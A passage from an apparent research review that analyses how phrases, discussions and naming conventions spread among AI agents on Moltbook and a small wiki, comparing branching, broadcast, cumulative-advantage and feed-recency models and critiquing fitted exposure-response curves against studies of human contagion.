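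De Marzo and colleagues excluded the threads that spam bots had flooded and fitted the rest with the same Python package. In the launch phase, the tail was consistent with a pure power law with an exponent of about 2.0. Over the whole period to October 2026, the exponent for posts with at least 100 comments was 2.22, but a lognormal fitted better than a pure power law, as did a power law with an exponential cutoff and an exponent of about 2.1. They conclude that the pure power law was a temporary feature of the launch.

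Yee and Koh's phrases all come from three weeks in the launch phase. They may not have changed in the same way, but there is no reason to assume that a fit to those weeks still holds.

It is uncertain why the tail changed, but one possible reason is that the eight-month data combine periods of very different activity. The busiest week had more than ten times as many active agents as weeks later in the year, so a post from February could attract a far larger discussion than one from September. If cascade sizes in each month followed a power law with its own upper limit, the combined tail would bend downwards even if agents chose what to comment on in the same way throughout.

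De Marzo and colleagues found an exponent of 2.22 for comments per post on Moltbook, higher than the 1.7 to 1.9 they cite from earlier work on people using Reddit. Very large discussions are therefore less common among the agents, relative to moderately large ones. Community sizes differ in the same way, with an exponent for the number of subscribers of 2.40 on Moltbook and about 1.86 on Reddit. But Reddit has had far more users and many more years to accumulate enormous threads, and no one has compared the two sites at the same age and size.

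### When the choice of curve matters

For many purposes, it matters that a distribution has a heavy tail, but not whether the tail follows a power law. Clauset and colleagues give the example of network engineers who want to know whether rare surges could overload their equipment. The engineers need to know that surges happen and roughly how large they are, but not which formula describes them. Someone deciding how to monitor Moltbook needs much the same information about large cascades.

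Simple measures can show how concentrated activity is without a fitted power law. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of Moltbook posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues report that the 0.49% of posts with at least 100 comments hold about 62% of all comments. The 62% figure seems to include threads flooded by spam, so the share for genuine discussions could be quite different. Spam would be a problem for a fitted curve too.

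The formula matters much more for predicting events larger than any in the data. Two curves can look the same up to the largest cascade seen so far but give very different odds of one ten times larger. For example, De Marzo and colleagues found that 21% of the wiki's pages attracted at least 5 agents, 9.7% at least 10, 3.1% at least 20 and 0.7% at least 40. In a power law, each doubling would divide the share by the same factor. Here the factor rises from 2.2 to 3.1 to 4.4, so the tail falls faster than a power law would. Extrapolating a power law from the first two figures would predict that 2.1% of pages reach 40 agents, three times the actual share.

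Similar limits appear in systems where agents work together on tasks. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) examined cascades of delegation, in which agents pass work on to other agents, and estimated an exponent of 2.28. A truncated power law fitted these cascades better than a pure power law or a lognormal. The paper attributes the cutoff to limits on how much text an agent can take in, how much it is allowed to generate and how much effort coordination requires. For an operator worried about runaway delegation, the position of the cutoff is more useful than the exponent.

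The shape of the curve can also help show what produced the data, since some mechanisms lead to a pure power law and others to a lognormal or a power law with a cutoff. It is little help on Moltbook, because the phrase data fail to distinguish a power law from a lognormal.

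## Why do a few cascades grow so large?

At least four mechanisms can produce many small cascades and a few enormous ones, even when no item is better than the rest. Each adoption may set off others in a chain. One agent may have a huge audience. Popular items may attract attention because they are already popular. Or new items may keep pushing old ones out of a short feed, so that chance determines which survive. All four produce heavy-tailed size distributions, but with different exponents and differently shaped cascade trees. On Moltbook, large discussions seem to result from large audiences, while on a small wiki where agents left one another notes, a model based on recency predicts cascade sizes well.

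### Chains of adoptions

The simplest model is a *branching process*, in which each adoption causes a random number of further adoptions, with an average of R, the reproduction number. If R is 0.9, the seed causes 0.9 adoptions on average, those cause 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 more, and so on. Including the seed, the mean cascade size is 1/(1 − R) for R below 1, which is 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99.

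The sizes of individual cascades vary widely around these averages. The table is based on the assumption that the number of further adoptions each adoption causes follows a Poisson distribution. This would hold if each adoption had many small, independent chances of causing another.

| R | Mean size | Cascades reaching 100 agents | Cascades reaching 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically none | practically none |
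| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | infinite | 8.0% | 2.5% |

At R = 0.9, 41% of cascades never spread beyond the seed, but about one in sixty reaches 100 agents. Every item in the model is equally contagious, so only chance separates the large cascades from the small ones.

At the critical point, R = 1, every cascade still ends, but the sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 3/2, up to a limit that depends on the population size. Just below the critical point, the same power law holds up to about 2/(1 − R)², which is 200 agents at R = 0.9 and 20,000 at R = 0.99. Above it, some cascades keep growing until no agents are left to reach. At R = 1.1, about 18% of cascades grow this large and the rest die out early, so the sizes form two separate groups instead of one smooth tail.

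Plain branching therefore produces a long power law only if R is very close to 1, and an explanation based on it must also give a reason for R to be that close. Its exponent is 1.5, while Yee and Koh report 2.57 for phrases on Moltbook. With an exponent of 1.5, 71% of the cascades that reach any given size also reach twice that size, compared with about a third with 2.57.

### One agent with a huge audience

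A cascade can also become large in a single step. If 10,000 agents read a post and 5% of them adopt what it suggests, the cascade has 500 adoptions even if none of those 500 agents passes it on. R, the average number of adoptions each agent causes, can therefore be far below 1 even when a few agents cause hundreds.

Saichev, Helmstetter and Sornette, in *Power Law Distributions of Offspring and Generation Numbers in Branching Models*, worked out the consequences for earthquakes, where one large shock can set off a great many aftershocks. Their mathematics applies to any branching process in which the number of direct "offspring" follows a power law. Call the exponent of that power law γ, and suppose that it lies between 2 and 3, so that the average is finite but the variance is not. There are two cases:

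- At the critical point, cascade sizes have an exponent of γ/(γ − 1), which is always between 1.5 and 2.
- Below the critical point, the largest cascades have an exponent of γ, the same as the audiences.

In the second case, the tail of cascade sizes has the same exponent, γ, as the tail of audience sizes. If R is only a little below 1, cascade sizes follow the critical exponent first and switch to γ at a size of very roughly (1/(1 − R))^((γ − 1)/(γ − 2)). With γ = 2.57, they switch at around 570 agents when R is 0.9, but at around 7 when R is 0.5.

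Real networks may not show the critical exponent of γ/(γ − 1). *Classes of critical avalanche dynamics in complex networks* (Radicchi, Castellano and colleagues, 2020) simulated a million cascades for each combination of network and spreading model. With γ set to 2.1, the formula gives 1.91, but on networks with two-way links the large cascades had the ordinary exponent of 3/2. A cascade in a network soon runs into agents it has already reached, whereas in a branching process every contact is new. With one-way links, the higher exponent appeared only when the largest hub could reach nearly the whole network, and then only in some models and among the smaller cascades. Either way, critical branching gives an exponent between 1.5 and 2, so it cannot explain a tail exponent of 2.57.

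The two cases also differ in the shape of a large cascade. Kortchemski (2012), in *Limit theorems for conditioned non-generic Galton-Watson trees*, studied very large trees from branching processes with R below 1 and heavy-tailed offspring counts. Such a tree almost always has a single hub whose direct offspring make up about a fraction 1 − R of the tree, while every other member has far fewer offspring. The hub is the seed with probability 1 − R, and otherwise is usually only a few steps from it.

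The depth of such a tree (the length of its longest chain) grows only with the logarithm of its size. At R = 0.5, a cascade of 10,000 agents would have about 5,000 adoptions directly under one hub and a longest chain of about 13 steps. At the critical point, if audience sizes don't vary too much, depth grows with the square root of size, so a cascade with four times as many agents has a longest chain about twice as long.

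The largest cascades among people also seem to owe their size mainly to broadcasting. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reaches this conclusion by comparing cascade size with "structural virality", the average distance between two members of the cascade tree. This distance is about 2 when everyone copies the seed directly, and about a third of the cascade size when the item passes along a single chain. The two measures were only weakly correlated among reposts on the Chinese site Weibo and citations of physics papers.

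### Popularity that builds on itself

In a third type of model, agents are more likely to adopt an item the more it has been used. Suppose that an agent introduces a new item with probability *p* and otherwise repeats an existing one, chosen with probability proportional to the number of times agents have used it. An item with 100 uses is then ten times as likely to be used next as an item with 10 uses. Network scientists call this *cumulative advantage* or *preferential attachment*.

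In the long run, the sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1 + 1/(1 − *p*), which is never below 2. Gleeson, Ward and colleagues (2013) point out in *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* that this is too steep for many examples of human popularity, such as baby names, hashtags and YouTube views, where the exponent is below 2 and typically close to 1.5. But the formula fits Moltbook's phrases well enough, since *p* = 0.36 gives an exponent of 2.57.

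Cumulative advantage also predicts that early arrivals do best, as they did on Moltbook. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) collected 20,040 posts from the site's first twelve days and divided the agents into four equal groups by the time of their first post. Agents in the earliest group received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 33, 16 and 1.9 in the later groups.

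Price and colleagues list several other explanations. The first group faced less competition, and its owners may have been more skilled or had help from the site, while the last group had only a few days to collect votes. The gap between the medians, 21 upvotes for the first group and 1 for the last, is also much smaller than the gap between the averages.

Attention was very unequal, with the top 1% of accounts receiving 97% of the upvotes. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and approaches 1 when one account has everything, was 0.992 for upvotes but 0.601 for posts written. So the inequality came much more from how agents responded to posts than from how many posts each agent wrote.

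However, these votes can't all reflect the judgement of separate, active agents. One post had 886,840 upvotes, nearly ten times the number of agents that Yee and Koh counted as active in the first three weeks. Many of its votes must have come from accounts that never wrote anything or that voted more than once.

### Competition for a short feed

Cumulative advantage requires agents to respond to an item's whole history, but many see only the top of a feed. Gleeson and colleagues modelled this case. Each user in their network has a screen with room for one item. At each step, a random user invents a new item with probability μ and otherwise reposts the item on their own screen. The invented or reposted item then replaces the one on each follower's screen.

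Suppose that μ is 0 and that every screen already shows something. Whenever one item gains a screen, another loses it, so the average item neither grows nor shrinks. This is the condition for a critical branching process, so competition for attention might keep R close to 1 without any tuning.

Innovation puts the system slightly below the critical point. The mean number of posts per item settles at 1/μ, so if one post in a hundred introduces a new item, the mean is 100, the same as with R = 0.99. If each user has ten followers, the number of posts per item follows a power law with exponent 3/2 up to a cutoff of about 1.8/μ², or 18,000 posts in this example. If audience sizes follow a power law with exponent γ between 2 and 3, the tail of the posts-per-item distribution has exponent γ/(γ − 1) without innovation and γ with it. These match the exponents for broadcasts at and below the critical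 point, respectively.

In this model, all items are equally good, and no user knows how popular an item has been. Some items still become extremely popular because they happen to get several reposts early on, which puts them on more screens and gives them more chances to be reposted again.

### Copying on a small wiki

The best-documented case among AI agents comes from a few small German wikis that agents edited in May and June 2026. Each agent was working through a series of questions that needed figures from public statistics sites, and many left notes for others with the same questions. De Marzo and colleagues analysed the 1,201 usernames, or handles, used to edit at least one page about these tasks. These handles account for 5,929 edits, 3,807 of them on 679 task pages.

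The typical handle was active for two hours, and no agent remembered anything from an earlier run. The pages lasted a median of about fifteen days before a moderator deleted them. Anything that passed from one group of agents to the next therefore had to pass through the pages.

The wiki's only overall list was a feed of recent edits, newest first. It showed no votes or totals, and newcomers had no directory to guide them. Agents could pick a page from the feed, guess a page's name or create a new page. When an agent added to an existing page for the first time, that page was among the 100 most recent lines of the feed in 89% of cases, and its latest edit was typically nine lines back.

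De Marzo and colleagues measured how a page's chance of being chosen depended on its share of those 100 lines. The relationship was nearly proportional, with a slope of 0.87, so a page with a fifth of the recent lines received about a fifth of the choices.

Pages with many lines in the feed also tend to have had many authors, so this could be cumulative advantage. The feed's short length made it possible to separate the two effects, and current visibility mattered much more than past popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, those with ten lines in the feed were about eight times as likely to be an agent's choice as those with one line. Among pages with similar numbers of lines, the chance rose by a factor of about 2.3 once a page had a few past authors, then stayed flat up to fifty.

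To test whether recency could produce the heavy tail, the researchers simulated agents that arrived one at a time, each making as many edits and visiting as many pages as a real agent. For each new visit, the simulated agent created a page with probability 0.26 and otherwise picked one of the last 100 feed lines at random. The 0.26 is the rate at which real agents created pages and was not tuned to fit the sizes. The table compares the results with the real pages and with two of the other mechanisms at the same rate of new pages.

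| Agents that wrote on the page | Real pages | Recency model | Branching, R = 0.74 | Cumulative advantage, *p* = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% | 21% | 13% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% | 9% | 5% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3% | 2% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The recency model comes close in every row, although the last row is based on only about five real pages. It works because each edit puts a page back at the top of the feed, where the next agent is more likely to choose it.

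The last two columns follow from the standard formulas. If 26% of visits create a page, the other 74% join an existing one, so each visit leads to 0.74 others on average. Pure cumulative advantage produces too few medium-sized pages. But plain branching fits at least as well as the recency model, so the page sizes alone could not have shown that recency was responsible. The evidence for recency is the record of which pages were visible when each agent chose.

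Even this record leaves some doubt about whether agents chose pages because they were prominent. Groups of agents received the same task at about the same time, and each task page concerned a particular source of questions. If fifty agents had the same task, their edits to its page would fill the feed, and a fifty-first agent with that task would go there because the page was relevant, whether or not it was prominent. Choices would then also be roughly proportional to each page's share of the feed. The model predicts the cascade sizes without including relevance, so relevance isn't needed to explain them, but agents may still have considered it.

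### Names and wording on the wiki

De Marzo and colleagues found the same near-proportional copying in the agents' choice of names. If 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. In a joint fit, the last thirty names had a weight of 0.83 and the thirty before them 0.19, so copying depended mostly on the most recent names. Names on the page where the newcomer first wrote had more weight than names in the feed (0.64 versus 0.37).

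The popular names changed within days. Many newcomers used "Watcher" on 17 June, "Feb" was popular a day later, and "Scout" and "OECD" were common by 20 June. Copying may not explain all of these, since the OECD was also a source of questions, and agents working on its figures could easily have thought of the name themselves.

In the copying model of names described earlier, newcomers copy pieces from the last thirty names and invent a new piece 7% of the time. The researchers chose that rate to match how many different pieces there were and how many times the most common one was used, so only the frequencies in between are a test of the model.

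For wording, the study followed 17 cases in which two forms competed, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. The chance that an agent used a form again rose almost in proportion to that form's share on the page, but it never quite reached 0 or 1. The researchers describe it with the formula

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

where ρ is the share of form A on the page, and μ_A and μ_B are the chances of writing A or B when the page contains only the other form. (These have nothing to do with the μ in Gleeson's model.) If both are 0.05 and 80% of the examples on the page use A, the next agent uses A with probability 0.77.

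The two constants measure habit, and their sum averages 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic choices such as capital letters. An agent that had seen only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. The language model already had typographic habits, whereas an agent could hardly produce a newly coined term without copying it.

When the page and the last thirty uses across the wiki favoured different forms, agents followed the page in 72% of 348 cases. The wiki's pages therefore became consistent in themselves but different from one another. A term could take over one page completely without spreading to the rest, so local copying does not necessarily produce one large cascade.

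An agent could change its handle during a run, so some of the 1,201 handles may belong to the same agent. De Marzo and colleagues argue that such changes would only make the effect of copying look weaker.

### The shape of Moltbook discussions

Yee and Koh's phrase cascades can't be reliably drawn as trees, because the order of posts doesn't show which earlier post an agent copied. The site does record what each comment replies to, so comment threads can be drawn this way. Their shape shows whether large discussions grow through long chains of replies or through many replies to the same post, though a thread tracks replies rather than adoptions.

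In their eight-month study of Moltbook, De Marzo and colleagues measured threads of 25 to 99 comments. The median depth was 3, counting a direct reply to the post as 1, and few threads went deeper than 7. Depth grew roughly as thread size to the power 0.1, and width (the largest number of comments at any one depth) grew roughly as thread size to the power 1.1. Under critical branching, both powers would be 0.5, so a thread with four times as many comments would be twice as deep and twice as wide. On Moltbook, it would be only about 15% deeper but between four and five times as wide.

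As Moltbook's threads gain comments, they get wider but barely deeper. Their depth multiplied by their width is therefore proportional to the number of comments. The same is true in critical branching and in discussions among people, so the difference is easy to miss from this product alone.

Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, counted replies at each level in 34,730 threads from the first week. Posts with any comments received 5.57 direct replies on average. Each direct reply received an average of 0.153 replies, and each of these second-level replies received 0.008. These rates imply 0.85 second-level replies and less than 0.01 third-level replies per post, for a total of 6.43 comments, matching the measured average. Replies to comments added only 15% to the size of a discussion, so a thread could grow large only if the post attracted many direct replies.

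This is close to the broadcast picture. For R = 0.15, Kortchemski's result implies that about 85% of a large tree is directly under one hub, and the logarithmic rule predicts a depth of about 2 for a thread of 50 comments. The rule is exact only for enormous trees, but it fits Moltbook's threads much better than critical branching does.

Several other studies found equally flat discussions. Zhang, Mei and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, found that 88.8% of comments over nine days replied directly to a post, and that only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that 93.4% of 11.25 million comments replied directly to a post, and that the longest chain had 7 levels. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a thread 48 levels deep, but long chains are very rare.

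The short chains may not be conversations either. Eziz found that when a comment received a reply, the median delay was 4.55 seconds. An agent that checks the site every half hour or every few hours would rarely reply that quickly, so many of these replies probably came from scripts or from agents that posted several times in one session.

The largest threads are harder to interpret. De Marzo and colleagues could not be sure they had every comment in threads with 100 or more, so they excluded those threads when measuring shape. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 3,504 posts, or 0.16% of the total, held 52.8% of all comments. These threads were very flat, and a handful of bots wrote most of the comments, which were short and formulaic. One bot commenting a thousand times can produce the same tree as a thousand agents commenting once, so a large, flat thread may be spam and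 does not by itself show a large audience.

At launch, thread depths clustered around one value, but their distribution over the full eight months had two peaks. De Marzo and colleagues do not explain the change. Threads stayed shallow throughout, so the change doesn't support critical branching as an explanation.

A cascade's shape can show that a post had a large audience, but not how it got one. Moltbook can rank its feed by votes, which would favour posts that are already popular. New comments also become rarer as a post ages, which favours recent posts. Both effects may operate at once, and their balance probably depends on what the site displays. The wiki's feed showed recent edits but no totals, and its agents mostly followed recent activity. When Hashemi and colleagues showed agents how many others had recommended each song, the agents favoured songs with more recommendations.

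### Several causes, one exponent

The size distribution of Moltbook's phrases can rule out some explanations, but not enough to leave only one. The table shows the conditions under which each explanation would produce an exponent of 2.57.

| Explanation | What would give 2.57 |
|---|---|
| Critical branching | Nothing, since the exponent is always between 1.5 and 2 |
| Broadcasts with R below 1 | Audiences with an exponent of 2.57 |
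| Cumulative advantage | New phrases in 36% of uses |
| Competition for a short feed | Some innovation, and audiences with an exponent of 2.57 |
| Ordinary language, without copying | A suitable mix of phrase lengths |

Four of the five explanations remain possible, and they would call for different responses. If broadcasts are responsible, an operator could prevent most large cascades by watching a few prominent accounts. If a short feed is responsible, the order in which the site shows posts matters more than the accounts. If the phrases are ordinary English, there is no cascade to prevent.

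A heavy tail alone is therefore not enough to identify its cause. On the wiki, plain branching and recency gave nearly the same page sizes. Researchers could separate current visibility from past popularity there only because they knew what was in the feed at each moment. Nobody outside the company has a comparable record for Moltbook's phrases.

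## Does repeated exposure make adoption more likely?

Among people, a second or third exposure usually makes adoption more likely, and later ones seem to add less. Agents on Moltbook that had seen a phrase several times were also more likely to use it than agents that had seen it once. Yee and Koh concluded that adoption there saturates, with each exposure adding less than the one before. But their fitted curve gets steeper over the first dozen exposures, with each adding more than the last. The curve may also reflect how common each phrase was more than any effect of repeated exposure.

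### Chance per exposure and total adoption

A response curve can plot either of two probabilities, and they can have quite different shapes. One is the chance that an agent adopts at its next exposure, given that it hasn't adopted already. The other is the cumulative chance that it has adopted by then. If h₁ is the chance at the first exposure, h₂ the chance at the second and so on, the cumulative chance after *x* exposures is

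F(*x*) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₓ)

The product is the chance that an agent still hasn't adopted after all its exposures. *Discontinuous Percolation Transitions in Epidemic Processes* (2012) uses the same product for epidemics in which the chance of infection changes from one contact to the next.

Under simple contagion, every exposure has the same chance *b* of causing adoption, so F(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *b*)^*x*. Suppose that *b* is 0.1 and that 1,000 agents see a tip ten times each. At the first exposure 100 of them adopt it, at the second 90 of the remaining 900 do, at the third 81, and at the tenth only 39. The cumulative curve flattens from the start because fewer agents are left to adopt, even though each of those agents is as likely to adopt at the tenth exposure as at the first. A flattening cumulative curve therefore doesn't rule out simple contagion.

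Under complex contagion, the chance of adoption at each exposure rises as exposures from different sources accumulate, so the cumulative curve is S-shaped. The extreme case is a fixed threshold τ, where F(*x*) is 0 below τ sources and 1 at τ or more. The chance per exposure may also fall, perhaps because an item grows stale. The table gives an invented example of each case, with the cumulative share in brackets. In the last column, the chance halves with each exposure.

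| Exposure | Simple | Complex | Falling chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% (10%) | 1% (1%) | 10% (10%) |
| 2nd | 10% (19%) | 4% (5%) | 5% (14.5%) |
| 3rd | 10% (27%) | 20% (24%) | 2.5% (16.6%) |
| 4th | 10% (34%) | 30% (47%) | 1.3% (17.7%) |
| 5th | 10% (41%) | 30% (63%) | 0.6% (18.2%) |

Cumulative adoption levels off both under simple contagion and when the chance of adoption falls with each exposure, but at very different levels. If the chance stays at 10%, nearly every agent eventually adopts a tip that keeps being repeated. If the chance starts at 10% and halves with each exposure, about 81% of agents never adopt the tip, however often they see it.

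### A model with memory

Dodds and Watts (2004), in *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, built a model that includes both simple contagion and thresholds. At each time step, everyone meets one other person at random. If that person has adopted the item, the meeting delivers a "dose" of influence with probability *p*. People remember the doses from the last *T* steps and adopt when the total reaches their own threshold. Someone who meets *K* adopters within that time adopts with probability

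P(*K*) = Σ C(*K*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*K* − *k*) P*k*

where the sum runs over *k* from 1 to *K*, C(*K*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *K* meetings deliver a dose, and P*k* is the share of people for whom *k* doses are enough. If one dose is enough for everyone, every P*k* is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is simple contagion. If everyone needs five equal doses and every meeting delivers one, nobody adopts before the fifth.

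Dodds and Watts found that, for a given length of memory, the population's behaviour depends mainly on P₁ and P₂, the shares that adopt after one and two doses. If P₁ is at least half of P₂, the item can spread from a very small number of initial adopters if *p* is high enough. If P₁ is less than half of P₂, the item may need a critical mass of initial adopters. In one of their examples, an item died out when 17.4% of the population had it at the start, but reached 90% when 17.5% did. If P₁ is also below 1/*T*, the item needs a critical mass at every value of *p*.

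Yee and Koh cite this paper for a separate class of contagion in which adoption saturates, but none of the three classes is that. If one dose works 10% of the time, P₂ is 19% under simple contagion and 14.5% with the halving chance. Half of either figure is below 10%, so both cases belong to the class that can grow from a tiny seed. (The exact results are for people who drop the item when their doses expire and can take it up again, so they apply only loosely to an agent's first use of a phrase.)

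### What the Moltbook fit shows

Yee and Koh fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of adoption, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is now the probability of adoption. For an agent with *x* exposures, they estimated

log-odds = −4.88 + 0.328*x* − 0.0074*x*²

They took the negative squared term as evidence of diminishing returns. Converting the log-odds back to probabilities gives a different picture.

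| Exposures | Probability of adoption | Change from the last exposure, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | – |
| 1 | 1.0% | +0.3 |
| 5 | 3.2% | +0.7 |
| 10 | 8.8% | +1.4 |
| 13 | 13.4% | +1.6 |
| 20 | 21.8% | +0.7 |
| 22 | 22.3% | +0.2 |
| 30 | 15.4% | −1.5 |
| 40 | 2.7% | −0.8 |

The probability of adoption rises faster with each exposure until about the 12th or 13th, and then the gains shrink. The 13th exposure adds more than five times as much as the first. From the start, each exposure adds less to the log-odds than the one before. But when adoption is rare, equal steps in log-odds multiply the probability by a nearly constant factor, so the probability can keep rising faster even as those steps shrink slightly.

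The sign of the squared term can't distinguish the theories anyway. Under simple contagion with *b* = 0.1, the log-odds of having adopted after one, two and three exposures are −2.20, −1.45 and −0.99, so each exposure adds less than the one before. The S-shaped curve *x*³/(*x*³ + 1000) accelerates until about the eighth exposure, but its log-odds, 3 ln(*x*/10), also rise by less with each exposure. A regression with a squared term would probably find a negative coefficient in both cases. Yee and Koh also compare their curve with a straight line for simple contagion, but cumulative adoption under simple contagion is nearly straight only while few agents have adopted.

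It isn't clear which of the two probabilities they modelled. If it was the chance at the next exposure, simple contagion would give a flat line, and a rise from 1% to 22% would be a sign of strong reinforcement. If it was cumulative adoption, the chance per exposure implied by the curve still rises, from about 0.3% at the first exposure to 1.8% at the fourteenth. Taken at face value, then, the early part of the curve looks more like complex contagion than like diminishing returns. (The hazard ratio from the same study points the other way, towards less adoption with each exposure.)

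The fall after 22 exposures is even less informative. A cumulative probability can't fall for a fixed group of agents. The fitted curve is a parabola, so it has to fall as steeply as it rose, and it returns to 0.8% at 44 exposures whether or not the data fall that far.

A better method is to estimate the probability of adoption separately for each number of exposures, without assuming a formula. There seem to be enough data, because the intercept's reported standard error of 0.001 requires at least several hundred thousand adoptions. The estimates would become noisy at high exposure counts, but they would show whether the curve really accelerates and whether it falls.

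### Hashtags on Twitter

Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg (2011), in *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics*, measured how adoption varied with repeated exposure among people. They collected more than three billion Twitter messages and studied the 500 hashtags mentioned by the most users. They assumed that a user paid attention to anyone to whom that user had addressed at least three messages. Each of these contacts who used a hashtag counted as one exposure to it. For each number *k*, they took all the users who had reached *k* exposures without adopting the hashtag and calculated the share who used it before their next exposure.

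The curve shows the chance of adoption at the next exposure, so simple contagion would give a flat line, but the average curve rose to a peak of about 2% after two to four exposures and then declined. Adoption therefore seemed more likely at the second exposure than at the first, but less likely at the tenth than at the third.

The shape of the curve varied by topic. Romero and colleagues measured "persistence", the area under the curve divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that contains it. Political and sports hashtags had high persistence, so repeated exposures kept much of their effect. The curves for conversational tags such as #cantlivewithout peaked high and then fell quickly. The researchers regard the political result as support for complex contagion, since people may want to see more others take a controversial position before they do so in public. However, they studied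 only hashtags that became popular, and they present the curves as predictions, not measurements of influence.

### Attention and visibility

The decline after the peak may occur because people with crowded feeds miss most of what they receive, rather than because repetition puts them off. Hodas and Lerman (2012), in *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, tracked 2,072 web links that 487,000 people shared on Twitter. Among users who had received a link exactly once, the chance of passing it on was roughly inversely proportional to the number of accounts they followed. The fitted formula gives about 3.4% for someone who follows 10 accounts and 0.6% for someone who follows 100.

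People with crowded feeds are also the ones who receive the same link dozens of times, so the high-exposure end of the average curve describes less responsive people than the low-exposure end does. When Hodas and Lerman divided the number of copies each user received by the number of accounts they followed, the curves for light, moderate and heavy users nearly coincided.

In a second study, *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion* (2013), Hodas and Lerman added data from Digg, a site where people voted for news stories. As exposures increased, the average chance of a response levelled off on Twitter and fell on Digg. After they allowed for how visible each message still was, the chance rose with every exposure on both sites. Digg also displayed a badge with the number of friends who had voted for a story, and higher numbers made people much more likely to vote. Hodas and Lerman call this simple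 contagion because more exposure always makes a response more likely. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, which requires each exposure to act independently, because the badge lets earlier votes strengthen the effect of later ones.

Many of the exposures that Yee and Koh counted may likewise be posts that never entered an agent's context window. If so, their curve would be weak evidence of how agents respond to what they read.

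### Centola's experiment

In all these studies, people who saw an item many times may have differed from people who saw it once. *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) avoided this problem by assigning contacts at random. The 1,528 participants joined an online health community, and each had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". When someone registered for a health forum, the system emailed that person's buddies to invite them too. Nobody outside the experiment could find or join the forum.

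Centola ran six trials, each with a clustered network and a random one. In the clustered network, a person's buddies were often also buddies with one another, so several invitations could reach the same person. In the random network, invitations were spread over more people. On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A simple contagion should instead do better in the random network, because fewer invitations go to people who have already had one.

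People were also significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after one. A third invitation increased the likelihood again, by a smaller but still significant amount. Invitations beyond the third made no significant difference, but Centola points out that few people received that many, so the experiment can't rule out that they had an effect.

This is the strongest evidence here that repetition can cause adoption, at least for one fairly demanding behaviour among people. Each buddy sent only one invitation, so the effect could come from hearing from a second person or simply from hearing twice. An experiment with AI agents could easily separate these explanations by showing some agents two posts from one author and others one post from each of two authors.

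### How pooling can mislead

Most response curves combine many people and many items, and the combined curve can have a shape that none of its parts has. Suppose that half of a population of agents adopts with a 30% chance per exposure and the other half with a 2% chance. At the first exposure, the average chance is 16%. The responsive agents soon adopt and drop out of the count, so the average among those left falls to about 6% at the sixth exposure and 3% at the eleventh. The data look as if repeated exposure makes agents less likely to adopt, although no agent's chance has changed. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, explains the declining Twitter curves this way and compares them to the rate at which former prisoners return to prison. That rate falls over time because those most likely to return have already gone back, not because individuals become less inclined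 to offend.

Pooling groups that differ in susceptibility can also make simple contagion look complex. *Emergent contagion complexity* (Tang, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network of 256 individuals in two groups with few links between them. The contagion was simple in both groups, but each adopting contact had a 1% chance per time step of converting a member of one group and a 4% chance in the other. The item spread further in the more susceptible group, so individuals with many adopting contacts mostly belonged to it. The typical chance of adoption per time step was therefore close to 1% with one adopting contact and close to 34% with ten. Under a single simple contagion, ten contacts can be at most ten times as effective as one. A researcher who didn't know about the groups would see an S-shaped curve and infer reinforcement.

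*Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger example of this illusion, in which every group has diminishing returns but the pooled data for groups of 20 show an apparent threshold at around nine adopters.

Agents with strict thresholds can just as easily be mistaken for agents following simple contagion. Suppose that half of the agents adopt after hearing from one source, a quarter need two sources, an eighth need three, and so on. Every agent has a strict threshold, but half of the remaining agents adopt with each additional source, exactly as they would under simple contagion with *b* = 0.5. Data on a single item could not distinguish the two populations, but data on several items might, because an agent with a fixed threshold of three would need three sources every time.

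Real populations seem to be mixed. *Competing contagion processes* (2017) describes a social network where some users changed their profile after one exposure to a meme, while others needed more. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) compares adoption rates at different numbers of adopting peers across many studies and finds ratios consistently below five. If everyone had the same fixed threshold, the adoption rate would jump from zero to 100% at that threshold.

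The same person may also respond differently at different times. Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) tracked 15 conspiracy theories among 7,416 users of X (formerly Twitter) in *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*. For a user's first theory, the effect of having more contacts who shared it quickly levelled off. For later theories the effect kept rising, and users with four or more of these contacts adopted the theory at almost double the rate of users with one. Tschofenig and colleagues see this as the cumulative pattern of complex contagion. But if each contact acted independently, as in simple contagion, four contacts should produce about four times the rate of one, so even for later theories the rate rose less than simple contagion would predict.

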